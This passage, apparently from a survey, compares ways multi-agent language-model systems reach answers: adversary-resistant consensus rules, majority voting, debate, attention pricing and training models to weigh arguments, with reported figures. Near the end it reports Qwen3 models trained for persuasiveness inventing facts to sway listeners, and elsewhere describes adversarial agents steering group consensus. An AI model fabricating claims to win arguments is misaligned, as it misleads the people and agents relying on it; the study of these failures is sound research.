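A stubborn agent discounts everything it hears, whether from honest agents or adversaries. Amir and colleagues propose that agents instead ignore only small disagreements. In their rule, an agent keeps its opinion if it is within $\varepsilon$ of its neighbours' average, and otherwise moves just far enough to be $\varepsilon$ away. Suppose a long line of agents starts at the true value of 0, except for a fixed agent at 1 in the middle. Under DeGroot's rule, they all end at 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the fixed agent affects only the nine nearest agents on each side. Amir and colleagues prove that a fixed agent's influence stays local if everyone has a limited number of neighbours and the number of agents within a given distance grows slowly enough. The proof does not cover large stars or complete networks, where a fixed agent can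 be everyone's neighbour.

Another approach is to discard the most extreme opinions. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) analyses a rule of this kind, with sensors and robots in mind. In each round, an agent guarding against up to $F$ adversaries drops the $F$ highest opinions above its own, or all of them if there are fewer. It does the same with the lowest opinions below its own, then averages what remains with its own opinion. The honest agents' opinions never leave the range spanned by their initial opinions.

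In the eleven-agent example with $F = 1$, suppose the adversary's opinion is five standard deviations too high. Every honest agent drops it in every round. All except the lowest also drop the lowest honest opinion, and the group converges on the average of the other nine. The expected squared error is 0.13, compared with 0.48 for the best level of stubbornness, and it would not grow if the adversary's opinion were more extreme. Discarding also adds little error when there is no adversary. Ten honest agents who use the rule have an error of 0.105, compared with 0.100 for a plain average.

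A less extreme adversary is harder to exclude. LeBlanc and colleagues point out that an adversary can still steer the consensus by holding a constant opinion within the honest agents' initial range. With $F = 1$ and a single adversary, however, this works only while honest opinions lie on both sides of the adversary's. Once they are all on one side, every agent that hears the adversary discards its opinion.

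The rule also needs a well-connected network, or honest agents may discard one another's opinions. For example, a network might have two groups of four agents, where each agent reads the other three members of its own group and two members of the other group. One group starts at 0 and the other at 1. With $F = 2$, each agent drops both opinions from the other group as extreme, so the groups never agree, even without an adversary.

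LeBlanc and colleagues work out exactly which networks guarantee that the honest agents reach consensus despite $F$ adversaries that each send the same opinion to everyone they reach. These are the networks in which every two groups of agents with no members in common meet at least one of two conditions. Either every member of one group reads at least $F+1$ agents outside that group, or at least $F+1$ members of the two groups combined each read at least $F+1$ agents outside their own group. Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022), in *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, checked the result with the proof assistant Coq.

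A complete network withstands the most adversaries, any number short of half its members. A star can't withstand even one, because a leaf hears only the hub and, with $F = 1$, discards the hub's opinion if it differs from the leaf's. A team of AI agents that all report to one coordinator is a star, so it couldn't use the rule. The condition is hard to verify in large networks of other shapes, because no efficient way of checking every pair of groups was known.

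Stubbornness works better than the discarding rule in sparse networks. It did so in Ballotta and colleagues' simulations when 100 agents had three neighbours each and two agents misbehaved. The comparison favoured stubbornness somewhat, because the researchers chose its level using the number and position of the misbehaving agents and an estimate of how far off those agents would be. The discarding rule needs only an upper limit on the number of adversaries.

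Discarding extreme opinions does the most harm when a lone dissenter is right, a case that can't be distinguished from an attack by the opinions alone. Suppose ten agents think the answer is 0 and the eleventh has worked out that it is 1. If the eleventh never moves and the others are completely open, they all end at 1. With the discarding rule and $F = 1$, the ten discard the right answer in every round and stay at 0. If the dissenter also follows the rule, its opinion falls to 0.1 after one round and then gradually to 0.

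The same trade-off appears when agents keep receiving evidence and only some can tell a false hypothesis from the true one. *A New Approach for Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Extensions to Byzantine-Resilience* (2019) describes a rule in which agents, roughly speaking, adopt the lowest probability that they or their neighbours give to each hypothesis. One informed agent can then rule out a false hypothesis for everyone its messages reach, but one adversary could rule out the true hypothesis in the same way. *A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning* (2019) describes a version that guards against up to $f$ adversaries in each agent's neighbourhood by discarding extreme beliefs. If some agents are uninformed, its guarantee requires at least $2f+1$ informed ones, so guarding against even one adversary takes at least three.

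## The case for voting without discussion

An adversary can spread its answer only if other agents listen, so a group can also protect itself by not talking. Each agent answers alone, and the group adopts the most common answer. Every agent therefore has a stubbornness of 1. The group combines answers only by counting votes, and an adversary has one vote like everyone else.

### The jury theorem

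The argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied juries in eighteenth-century France. His theorem is about voters who choose between two answers, one of them right. Each voter is right with the same probability, which is above 1/2, and their errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right in a larger group (comparing groups of odd size, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If nine agents are each right 70% of the time, at least five of them are right with probability

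$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{9-k} \approx 0.90.$$

Three such agents have a correct majority 78% of the time, and 25 have one 98% of the time. If one of the nine is an adversary that always votes for the wrong answer, the majority is still right 81% of the time. But voting makes a group less accurate than its members when each member is wrong more often than right. Nine agents that are each right 40% of the time have a correct majority 27% of the time.

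The size of the majority also shows how far to trust it. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand and each agent is independently right 70% of the time, a 5–4 majority is right 70% of the time and a 7–2 majority 99% of the time. A discussion that ends in unanimity erases this information.

With more than two possible answers, each agent only has to be more likely to pick the right answer than any other single answer for a large vote to be reliable. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, derive a lower bound on how often such a vote is right. If each agent picks the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong ones 20% of the time, the bound guarantees that a vote among 1,000 independent agents will be right at least 99% of the time.

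### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li mainly argue that most of the benefit people attribute to multi-agent debate comes from the vote at the end. In support, they prove that discussion does not change an agent's expected accuracy in a simple model of language-model agents.

An agent's belief in this model is a list of imaginary votes, much like the imaginary records of Zollman's scientists. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the list. It then reads everyone's answers, including its own, and adds one vote to the list for each. All agents start with the same list and read the same answers, so their lists stay identical. Suppose the list has $M$ votes, of which a share $a_t$ are for the right answer. On average, $Na_t$ of the $N$ agents will answer correctly, so the expected share after the next round is

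$$E[a_{t+1}] = \frac{Ma_t + Na_t}{M+N} = a_t.$$

This process is a martingale, which means that the expected share of right answers after the agents vote again equals the current share. For example, if seven of the ten votes so far are right, five agents add 3.5 right answers on average, making 10.5 out of 15, which is still 70%. In a particular debate, five right answers would raise the share to 80% and two would lower it to 60%, but these changes cancel over many debates.

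The group's vote can still get worse, because the agents' answers now depend on the same random drift. In this example, with two possible answers, a majority of the five agents is right 83.7% of the time before they read one another's answers and 82.6% of the time after one exchange. The drop is larger when the agents are more persuadable. If the initial list is worth only one vote, split 0.7 to 0.3, the majority's accuracy falls to 78.0%, although each agent is still right 70% of the time.

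The assumption most open to dispute is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons given for them. If correct arguments are more convincing than incorrect ones, right answers should spread. The proof also requires identical agents who all read everyone's answers. Choi and colleagues show that its condition can fail when agents are connected in a line or a ring. If agents have different beliefs but all read everyone's answers, the result holds for the group's average belief, provided their lists are equally long. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this theory with one by Hu and colleagues, in which agents treat one another's answers as evidence about an underlying concept. Under the assumptions of Hu and colleagues, debate can outperform voting.

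### The experiments behind the theorem

Choi and colleagues compared five-agent debates with a vote on the agents' initial answers. They used seven benchmarks, ranging from arithmetic to medical questions, and two small models. These were the average scores:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Everyone reads everyone, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
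| Everyone reads everyone, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Sparse network, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| One central agent combines the answers, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The vote scored highest for both models, and the design with a central agent did worse than a single agent. For Qwen, however, the vote's lead over two-round debate on the complete network came entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. With three copies of GPT-4, the differences on four benchmarks were at most about 1.5 points.

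The average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly constant over five rounds of debate on most benchmarks, as the theorem predicts. On formal logic, though, the Qwen agents' average accuracy fell from 49% after round 1 to 40% after round 5, so debate may work less well there than the theorem predicts.

On the medical questions, voting also did worse than Condorcet's theorem suggests. One Qwen agent scored 78.7%. Five independent voters with that accuracy would have a correct majority 93% of the time, but the actual vote scored 79.4%, since copies of a model often make the same mistake. In arithmetic, voting raised the score from 81% to 99%, so the agents evidently shared fewer errors there.

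Small technical choices can change whether debate or voting scores higher. When Choi and colleagues extracted the final answers with an older method, debate scored 75% and voting 67% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a more reliable method, voting scored 94% and debate 89%.

### Counting the changed answers

One can judge a round of discussion without any theory of belief by counting the answers that change. Let $a$ be the share of agents that are right, $p$ the probability that a wrong agent becomes right, and $q$ the probability that a right agent becomes wrong. After the round, the share is

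$$a' = a + (1-a)p - aq.$$

The round helps only if $(1-a)p$ exceeds $aq$. If the two rates stay constant, accuracy tends to

$$a^* = \frac{p}{p+q},$$

and each round multiplies the distance to that level by $1-p-q$. From 70%, rates of $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.1$ lead to 72% after one round and 75% in the long run. Doubling both rates gives 74% after one round but still 75% in the long run. Greater persuadability of this indiscriminate kind only changes the speed. To raise the final accuracy, agents have to become more willing to leave wrong answers relative to right ones.

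*MarkovScale* (2026) applies the same accounting to a single model that keeps revising its own answer. A round can lower accuracy even when $p$ is larger than $q$. Suppose that 80 of 100 agents are right, with $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.15$. A wrong agent is twice as likely to become right as a right agent is to become wrong. But on average, 6 of the 20 wrong agents become right and 12 of the 80 right agents become wrong, so accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. If the rates stayed constant, accuracy would eventually fall to 67%.

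The more accurate agents already are, the harder it is for discussion to help them. For discussion to help at 90% accuracy, $p$ has to be more than nine times $q$, while at 30% accuracy $p$ can be less than half of $q$. This may be why Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, found larger gains from debate on harder benchmarks. They ran five-round debates with two small models on eight test sets. Voting beat debate in 11 of the 16 comparisons, but debate did better for both models on formal logic and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions where the models scored about 30%.

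Task and team mattered in the debates of Wynn and colleagues as well. They tested ten groups of three agents, each on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Groups that improved | Groups that got worse | Range of changes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0 | 10 | −8.0 to −0.8 |
| MMLU | 3 | 7 | −12.0 to +5.6 |
| GSM8K | 6 | 4 | −6.8 to +4.4 |

The largest loss was in a group of one Llama and two weaker Mistrals, whose accuracy on MMLU fell from 40% to 28%. The accuracy of a group of three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model, changed by less than a point on every benchmark. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Telling them they would score points only for correct answers did not reduce these harmful changes.

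In practice, then, $p$ and $q$ depend on what the other agents say. If members of a majority seldom switch sides, as in the human groups that Becker, Guilbeault and Smith studied, a vote after discussion usually gives the same answer as a vote before it.

### Logic puzzles, where debate did much better

The strongest results for debate come from *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025). In this study, teams of agents solved puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth; knaves, who always lie; and spies, who may do either. Each character made a statement, and the agents had to work out everyone's role. A typical team consisted of GPT-5 nano, Qwen-Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each agent first proposed a full solution. The team then discussed the characters one at a time, and agents could revise their answers after each discussion. Finally, the team voted on every character's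 role.

| Puzzles solved completely | 4 characters | 6 characters | 8 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote before discussion | 17% | 6% | 3% |
| Vote after discussion | 69% | 47% | 36% |
| Average agent before discussion | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Average agent after discussion | 77% | 56% | 45% |

Voting without discussion solved fewer puzzles here than the average agent, probably because two weak agents could outvote a strong one and because voting on each role separately can combine parts of incompatible solutions. Discussion also helped the individual agents, so the vote alone can't explain the gain. A plausible reason is that agents can check a proposed solution against the characters' statements, which gives good arguments an advantage that Choi and colleagues' model leaves out.

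But the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the exchange. Going through a puzzle one character at a time gives each agent several more chances to think, and there was no comparison group of agents that did this alone. A stronger model could also break ties in the final vote. Conformity was high even on these puzzles. Agents that began a round in a correct majority ended it right more than 97% of the time, while those in an incorrect majority corrected themselves between 3.6% and 34.4% of the time, depending on the model.

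### Comparisons with equal effort

A three-agent debate with three rounds produces nine answers, so a fair comparison is with a vote over nine independent answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) makes this comparison with 23 open-weight models, chosen to be small enough that they could still improve on the benchmarks.

| | One agent | Debate (3 agents, 3 rounds) | Vote over 9 answers |
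|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

The debates did correct errors, and helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones, contrary to what Wynn and colleagues had found. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange of answers. But voting did as well as debate or slightly better. Debate took 1.6 times as long, and agents processed 3.4 times as much text because they had to reread one another's answers. Teams of three different models also scored slightly lower (88.4%) than a vote over nine answers from the same models (89.4%).

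Ferreira and colleagues found that long debates can exceed the amount of text a model can read at once without any warning. Before they corrected for this, debate seemed to score 1.8 points lower than voting, so some earlier studies may have underrated debate.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compares debate with the same agents reconsidering their answers alone. Debate raised Qwen's accuracy only slightly, from 88.0% in the initial vote to 89.2%, but had a much larger effect on agreement. In one comparison, Qwen agents were unanimous 99.3% of the time after debate and 83.6% of the time after reconsidering alone. They were unanimously wrong 13.7% of the time after debate and 8.8% of the time after reconsidering alone. An operator who treats disagreement as a warning would therefore miss more errors with debate, even if average accuracy rises a little.

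In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), deliberation made panels of AI judges more accurate only when the panels were diverse. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in diverse seven-judge panels. It fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels without that diversity, a drop small enough to be chance. In these less diverse panels, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one.

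Most of these tests use small models and questions with short answers, so they provide little evidence about how the best models of late 2026 would do on problems that take hours of work. On the kind of question they cover, the baseline for debate is a vote over independent answers, and debate often does no better. Several groups have modified debate so that right answers carry more weight, and have gotten better results.

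### Estimates by people and by models

The best-known warning against discussion among people comes from Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. In their experiment, 144 participants answered questions about Switzerland, and Madirolas and de Polavieja later reanalysed the answers. Participants who learned the others' average estimate, or all the individual estimates, moved closer together and became more confident, but the group's collective error did not improve. As the range of estimates narrowed, the true value ended up nearer its edge, so an outsider who used the range to judge the uncertainty would have been misled.

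This shows that social influence can make a group look more reliable than it is, but influence can also change accuracy. It made the group's mean more accurate in the decentralised networks of Becker, Brackbill and Centola. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduces the Swiss results in a mathematical model and concludes that influence is neither helpful nor harmful in general. Its effect depends on how accurate and how diverse the initial estimates are.

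Participants in the Swiss experiment saw numbers without reasons. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), language models estimated the number of small plastic disks in 14 photographs of jars, which held between 38 and 589 disks. Seeing one another's numbers made their estimates somewhat more accurate, and discussion improved them much more. In discussion, the models may have compared ways of counting, which they could not learn from numbers alone.

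### When agents hold different facts

Voting combines agents' judgments without pooling the facts behind them. Suppose three agents have to choose between two job candidates, and the better candidate is the one with more positive findings. All three agents know of three findings for candidate A and one for candidate B, and each also has a different private finding for B. Each agent counts three findings for A and two for B, so they all vote for A. But together they have four findings for B, so B is the right choice. Condorcet's theorem doesn't help because every voter is wrong, and a hundred more agents with the same shared facts and one private finding each for B would also vote for A.

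Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) uses a hiring task of this kind, in which language models first answer alone and can then disclose their private notes. One round of full disclosure would be enough to solve the example above. The agents would only have to accept the new facts and count again, without deferring to anyone's opinion.

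Groups of people often fail to share facts that only one member knows. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) cites a review of 65 studies in which groups spent much more time on information everyone had than on information only one member had. These groups were far less likely to find the right answer than groups in which every member had all the relevant information.

Language models have similar trouble. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks on subjects such as healthcare and organisational planning, five of them adapted from experiments with people. Agents decide alone, discuss, and decide again. *Consilience* (2026) reports that in tests of 15 models from four families, groups with enough information between them still often settled on a wrong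 answer. Neither a model's size nor its general reasoning ability reliably predicted success.

Even when agents share the relevant facts in discussion, they may weigh them badly. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) found that a model making the final decision was swayed by labels showing which agents held each fact, and favoured facts that more agents knew. Being widely known does not make a fact more important, so favouring such facts is another form of the double counting that DeMarzo and colleagues described.

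These failures weaken the case for free discussion, but a vote without discussion still cannot solve a true hidden profile. The same limit applies when agents explore separately and discover different things, as in the ARC-AGI-3 experiments, where teams gained from sharing their findings. If the private facts are few and easy to list, an operator can collect them and give every agent the full list before the vote. In the hiring example, each agent would then count four findings for B and three for A. This does not work when the agents hold more material than anyone can list, or when nobody knows which facts matter until someone else explains why.

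## The case for being selective about whom and what to believe

Agents that hold different facts have to listen to one another, but they don't have to give every source and argument the same weight. The earlier accounting of changed answers showed that a group's final accuracy rises only if its members become more willing to abandon wrong answers relative to right ones. Several studies of language models therefore focus less on how persuadable agents are overall than on whether they are persuaded by good reasons and reliable sources.

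Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, work out when such selectivity pays. Each agent starts with a probability for every possible answer, and the group's final belief is a weighted average of these initial beliefs. Its expected squared error is

$$\sum_j a_j r_j - D,$$

where $a_j$ is agent $j$'s influence weight on the question, $r_j$ its own expected squared error and $D$ the weighted spread of the agents' beliefs. (With equal weights, this is the identity that Becker and colleagues used for human groups.) Shifting influence to the agents who are best at a particular question lowers the first term. It can also shrink $D$, the benefit of averaging, so it pays only if those agents are sufficiently better than the rest.

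Selectivity helps most when the less competent agents share a mistake. Suppose five agents face a question with four possible answers. One agent knows the subject and gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. The other four give it 0.2 and all give 0.6 to the same wrong answer. An equal average puts 0.34 on the right answer and 0.49 on the wrong one, so the group gets it wrong. It would get it right by following the most confident agent. If the other four had no idea and gave every answer 0.25, the equal average would still favour the right answer.

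Language models are already influenced by some agents more than others, though not always for good reasons. Bause and colleagues ran debates among five agents, using GPT-5.4 Mini and two Qwen2.5 models, and found that influence shifted from question to question and went mainly to agents that were more confident than the others. Competent agents and agents with certain assigned roles also tended to have more influence. The confident agents were hard to persuade, but not always because they were competent.

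### Attention width

The wiring of a network shows what each agent could read. Liu and colleagues argue that this is a poor guide to what influences a language model, which has limited room for text and concentrates on a few salient sources. In their model, agent $i$ scores each source $j$ by multiplying two numbers: its exposure to $j$'s messages, and $j$'s "social power", which is high when well-read agents read $j$. If $s_{ij}$ is the score, the influence of $j$ on $i$ is

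$$C_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}^{1/\beta}}{\sum_k s_{ik}^{1/\beta}}.$$

The attention width $\beta$ controls how strongly the agent favours its top sources. For an agent with four sources whose scores are in the ratio 4:3:2:1, the shares are:

| Attention width | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 26% | 7% | 1% |
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
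| 3 | 30% | 27% | 24% | 19% |
| Unlimited | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Narrow attention can reduce a large group's effective sample size to just a few agents. Suppose every other agent's top source is the same hub, and the hub's top source is some agent $g$. At the narrowest setting, the hub and $g$ read only each other, and everyone else reads only the hub. Solving $s = sT$ then gives the hub and $g$ half of the influence each, so the effective sample size is 2.

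The group does little better if attention is slightly less narrow. When every agent gives at least half of its attention to its top source, the hub has at least a third of the influence, by Golub and Jackson's argument about prominent groups. The hub gives at least half of its own attention to $g$, so $g$ has at least half as much influence as the hub. The effective sample size therefore cannot exceed 7.2, even among a million agents. Liu and colleagues prove a general cap of 8 for sufficiently narrow attention, which applies only when everyone favours the same hub.

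With very wide attention, the effective sample size approaches

$$\frac{\bigl(\sum_i d_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i d_i^2},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of agents that agent $i$ reads, provided that all links are mutual. This equals the size of the group only if everyone has the same number of links. The star with 100 leaves therefore stays at about 8.5 however widely its agents spread their attention. Mutual links matter too. If every agent in a large group reads ten agents but they all read the same ten, the effective sample size is 10.

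### Charging for attention

Each agent has a limited amount of attention to give, but nothing limits how much a popular source receives. Liu and colleagues fix this with a price $y_j$ for each source, which starts at 1 and reduces the source's weight in everyone's allocation:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}^{1/\beta}/y_j}{\sum_k s_{ik}^{1/\beta}/y_k}, \qquad y_j \leftarrow y_j \sum_i C_{ij}.$$

After each round, a source's price rises if it received more than one agent's worth of attention and falls if it received less. Prices stop changing when every source receives exactly one agent's worth.

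Suppose each of eleven agents gives half of its attention to one popular agent and 5% to each of the other ten. The effective sample size is 3.6. The popular agent receives 5.5 units of attention in total, and the others receive 0.55 each. Dividing each weight by the total attention its source receives makes all the weights equal, which raises the effective sample size to 11. Less regular networks need more than one update, and the first round always uses the old weights. Liu and colleagues prove that if every source receives exactly 1 unit of attention in every round, the group's average gives every initial opinion equal weight, however stubborn the agents are, as long as they are all equally stubborn.

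Tests of the rule mainly used copies of Qwen2.5-7B, with a confidently wrong agent at the hub. In a version of HiddenBench, 24 agents each held a different clue to a problem. In the game Werewolf, 16 agents discussed which of them was the werewolf and then voted.

| | HiddenBench | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy from widening attention | 64 points | 61 points |
| Narrow attention with pricing, first round | 10% | 5% |
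| Narrow attention with pricing, last round | 61% | 18% |
| Narrow attention with prices fully adjusted every round | about the same as the last round | 24% |

The collapse under narrow attention did not occur when the researchers removed the incorrect source from the hub. Adding agents did not dilute that source's influence, at least up to the network sizes in the table.

A simpler test, in which agents estimated a number, supports the claim that how open agents are overall matters less than which sources they are open to. Under narrow attention, the group's error was about 42 on the study's scale, whether agents gave others 30% or 70% of the weight. Wide attention reduced it to about 11.5. When agents did not favour well-read sources at all, the error was 5.5, even with narrow attention.

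The researchers limited each agent's attention themselves by showing it only the messages of its highest-weighted sources, enough to cover 90% of its calculated attention. The experiments therefore don't show how narrow language models' attention really is, and the results apply most directly to systems that filter messages by the sender's prominence.

Pricing also limits the influence of a popular source that is right. In the example with one knowledgeable agent and four mistaken ones, equal influence would lead the group to the wrong answer. In Liu and colleagues' own experiment with unequal agents, each agent in a network had to pick a colour that differed from its neighbours'. Groups with the stronger models at the centre had fewer clashes than groups with them at the edge, with 1.5 fewer among 8 agents and 10.6 fewer among 50. Pricing protects a group when nobody knows which agents are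 reliable, but an operator who does know can do better.

### Varied starting answers and stated confidence

In Choi and colleagues' model, debate leaves accuracy unchanged on average because agents count answers without judging which are better. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu and colleagues modify the debate by starting with more varied answers, so that the right one is more likely to be among them, and by having agents state how confident they are.

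One way to vary the starting answers is to generate ten and pick five that include as many distinct answers as possible. This raised the share of debates with at least one right answer at the start from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. However, the selection discards some of the information about how many of the ten gave each answer. If six are right and the other four are wrong in different ways, the debate starts with one right answer and four different wrong ones. The agents then have to recognise the right answer on its merits, whereas a majority vote among the original ten would have found it.

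Zhu and colleagues' proof that variety helps assumes that debates are at least as likely to succeed when more distinct answers are present. The data support this only slightly. Across 26,624 debates per model, the correlation between initial variety and the gain from debate was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. Both correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but initial variety explains less than 1% of the variation in the gain.

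Agents in the debate rate their confidence from 0 to 10, and more confident answers add more to every agent's list of imaginary votes. In the earlier example, seven of the ten votes so far are right and five agents answer. If right answers count for 0.8 of a vote and wrong ones for 0.5, the expected share of right votes rises from 70% to 72.2%. If those weights are swapped, it falls to 67.7%. Zhu and colleagues prove that agents' expected accuracy rises when more confident answers are more often right.

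Unless a model is trained to report its confidence accurately, its stated confidence may be a very poor guide to whether it is right. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, asked GPT-4o for medical decisions after a physician had suggested an answer without explaining it. On a scale from 0 to 100, its average confidence was only about 1 to 2 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained their debating models by rewarding high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones, and by rewarding them for reaching the right answer after reading the other agents' answers and ratings.

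These are the averages over their eight test sets:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 69.1% | 66.5% |
| Vote without discussion | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| Debate with varied starting answers | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| The same, with training to pick the best answer but no confidence ratings | 73.1% | 69.3% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 74.2% | 70.3% |
| Debate with varied starting answers and trained confidence | 75.1% | 70.6% |

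With both changes, debate beat the vote by about 2.5 points. The comparison somewhat favours debate, because the best debates used ten candidate answers and a model with extra training, while the vote used five answers from a model without extra training. But confidence also helped on two benchmarks not used in training. On GPQA, for example, debate with trained confidence scored 35.0% for Qwen and 35.2% for Llama, against 33.5% and 29.0% for the vote.

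### Training agents both to resist and to accept

Developers can also train selectivity directly, by rewarding a model both for keeping right answers under pressure and for accepting corrections to wrong ones. A model rewarded only for keeping right answers can get the full reward by never changing its mind, and one rewarded only for accepting corrections can get it by always giving way.

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, measured both sides. A model answered a multiple-choice question, and the researchers then argued with it for three rounds. If its answer was wrong, they argued for the right one. If it was right, they argued for a plausible wrong one. Half of the test covered professional and academic knowledge; the other half consisted of safety questions, where the right answer is the safe one. (The halves were not quite equal in size.)

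On the knowledge questions, the nine models accepted 93% of corrections on average and abandoned 79% of their right answers when the researchers pushed them to change. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 99% and abandoned 97%, while GPT-4o was more selective, accepting 85% and abandoning 51%.

Tan and colleagues then tried three remedies on Llama. One was an instruction to consider the evidence critically. The other two used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one response in each pair it is shown. One version trained Llama only to resist false arguments, while the other also trained it to accept true ones.

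| | Knowledge: corrections accepted | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Safety: corrections accepted | Safety: right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| Instruction | 98.6% | 94.8% | 87.3% | 81.1% |
| Training to resist | 14.4% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Training to resist and accept | 89.4% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 14.0% |

Training a model to resist persuasion made it stubborn. Balanced training worked well on safety questions, but on knowledge questions the model still gave up nearly three-quarters of its right answers.

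A likely explanation is that safe answers resemble one another, so the model could learn to recognise them whatever the argument. Its accuracy before any persuasion rose from 72% to 89% on safety questions but stayed at about 37% on knowledge questions. Training can teach a model to keep answers it already gets right, but it is harder to teach it to judge arguments about questions it can't answer on its own.

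### Sound arguments and persuasive ones

Selective agents need a way to tell a sound argument from a false but persuasive one. Zhu, Pan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on 308 medical questions. After the model answered, a physician disagreed and proposed another answer, with or without an explanation. The valid explanations came from the question set, and GPT-4o wrote the false ones after the researchers told it that a wrong option was correct.

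| What the physician added | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.6% | 1.2% |
| A claim of authority | 28.3% | 3.8% |
| An explanation | 93.5% | 31.2% |
| Both | 97.8% | 38.7% |

Valid explanations succeeded three times as often as false ones, but most of this difference may have little to do with the explanations. Even when the physician gave no reasons, GPT-4o changed its answer 16 times as often if the original answer was wrong, so it could evidently distinguish, to some extent, which of its answers were unreliable. A valid explanation multiplied the odds of a change by about 59, and a false one by about 37. The soundness of the argument thus seems to have added fairly little to the effect of giving any argument at all.

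An agent with such imperfect judgment can still gain from listening to honest colleagues. GPT-4o got about 70% of these questions right on its own. Suppose it hears an explained answer from a colleague who is also right 70% of the time, with independent errors, and responds at the rates in the table. Its accuracy rises to about 83%. Listening helps as long as the colleague is right more than about 44% of the time. But if the colleague always argues for a wrong answer, GPT-4o's accuracy falls to 48%.

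Tan and colleagues' results also suggest that agents should be selective. They compared arguing for an answer with simply repeating it. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, appeals to evidence raised the share of corrections the models accepted from 78% to 86%, but also raised the share of right answers they abandoned from 32% to 41%. For the seven smaller open models, arguments worked no better than repetition.

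Judging the source is no easier if the agent has to rely on what others claim about it. Zhu, Pan and colleagues also told models that a physician had been right in all nine previous cases and the model wrong in all nine. With that record, Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, corrected 70% of its wrong answers when the physician was right, up from 32% without any record. But it also abandoned 11.1% of its right answers when the physician was wrong, up from 1.6%. Trusting someone with such a record is sensible if the record is real, but the models couldn't check. An operator who wants agents to weigh one another's track records should therefore supply those records itself instead of letting the agents report their own.

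More capable models may be harder to mislead. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research which found that larger models and models trained to reason were less easily persuaded. But a model can be hard to persuade without being selective. On Tan and colleagues' safety questions, GPT-4o abandoned only 12% of its right answers but also accepted only 26% of corrections. The direct comparison of valid and fabricated medical explanations also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so it is weak evidence about how well the best models of late 2026 judge arguments.

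Speakers may also adapt to their listeners. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained small Qwen3 models with a reward that depended only on how far they shifted a listener's belief. The models became more persuasive, partly by inventing facts. Against stubborn listeners, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six, and models trained against these listeners used false information more often than models trained against neutral ones. If agents are rewarded for winning arguments, making their listeners more stubborn may therefore lead them to argue less honestly.

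Outside evidence can help an agent withstand persuasion, if it is genuine. When three physicians unanimously backed the same wrong answer, GPT-4o abandoned 22% of its right answers. Also telling GPT-4o that the current clinical guideline supported its original answer cut that share to 0.7%. But GPT-4o never saw the guideline, and the researchers tested only cases where its original answer was right. A false claim about the guideline might protect a wrong answer just as well, so agents need to be able to look up the guideline themselves.

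## Whether language-model agents update as the models assume

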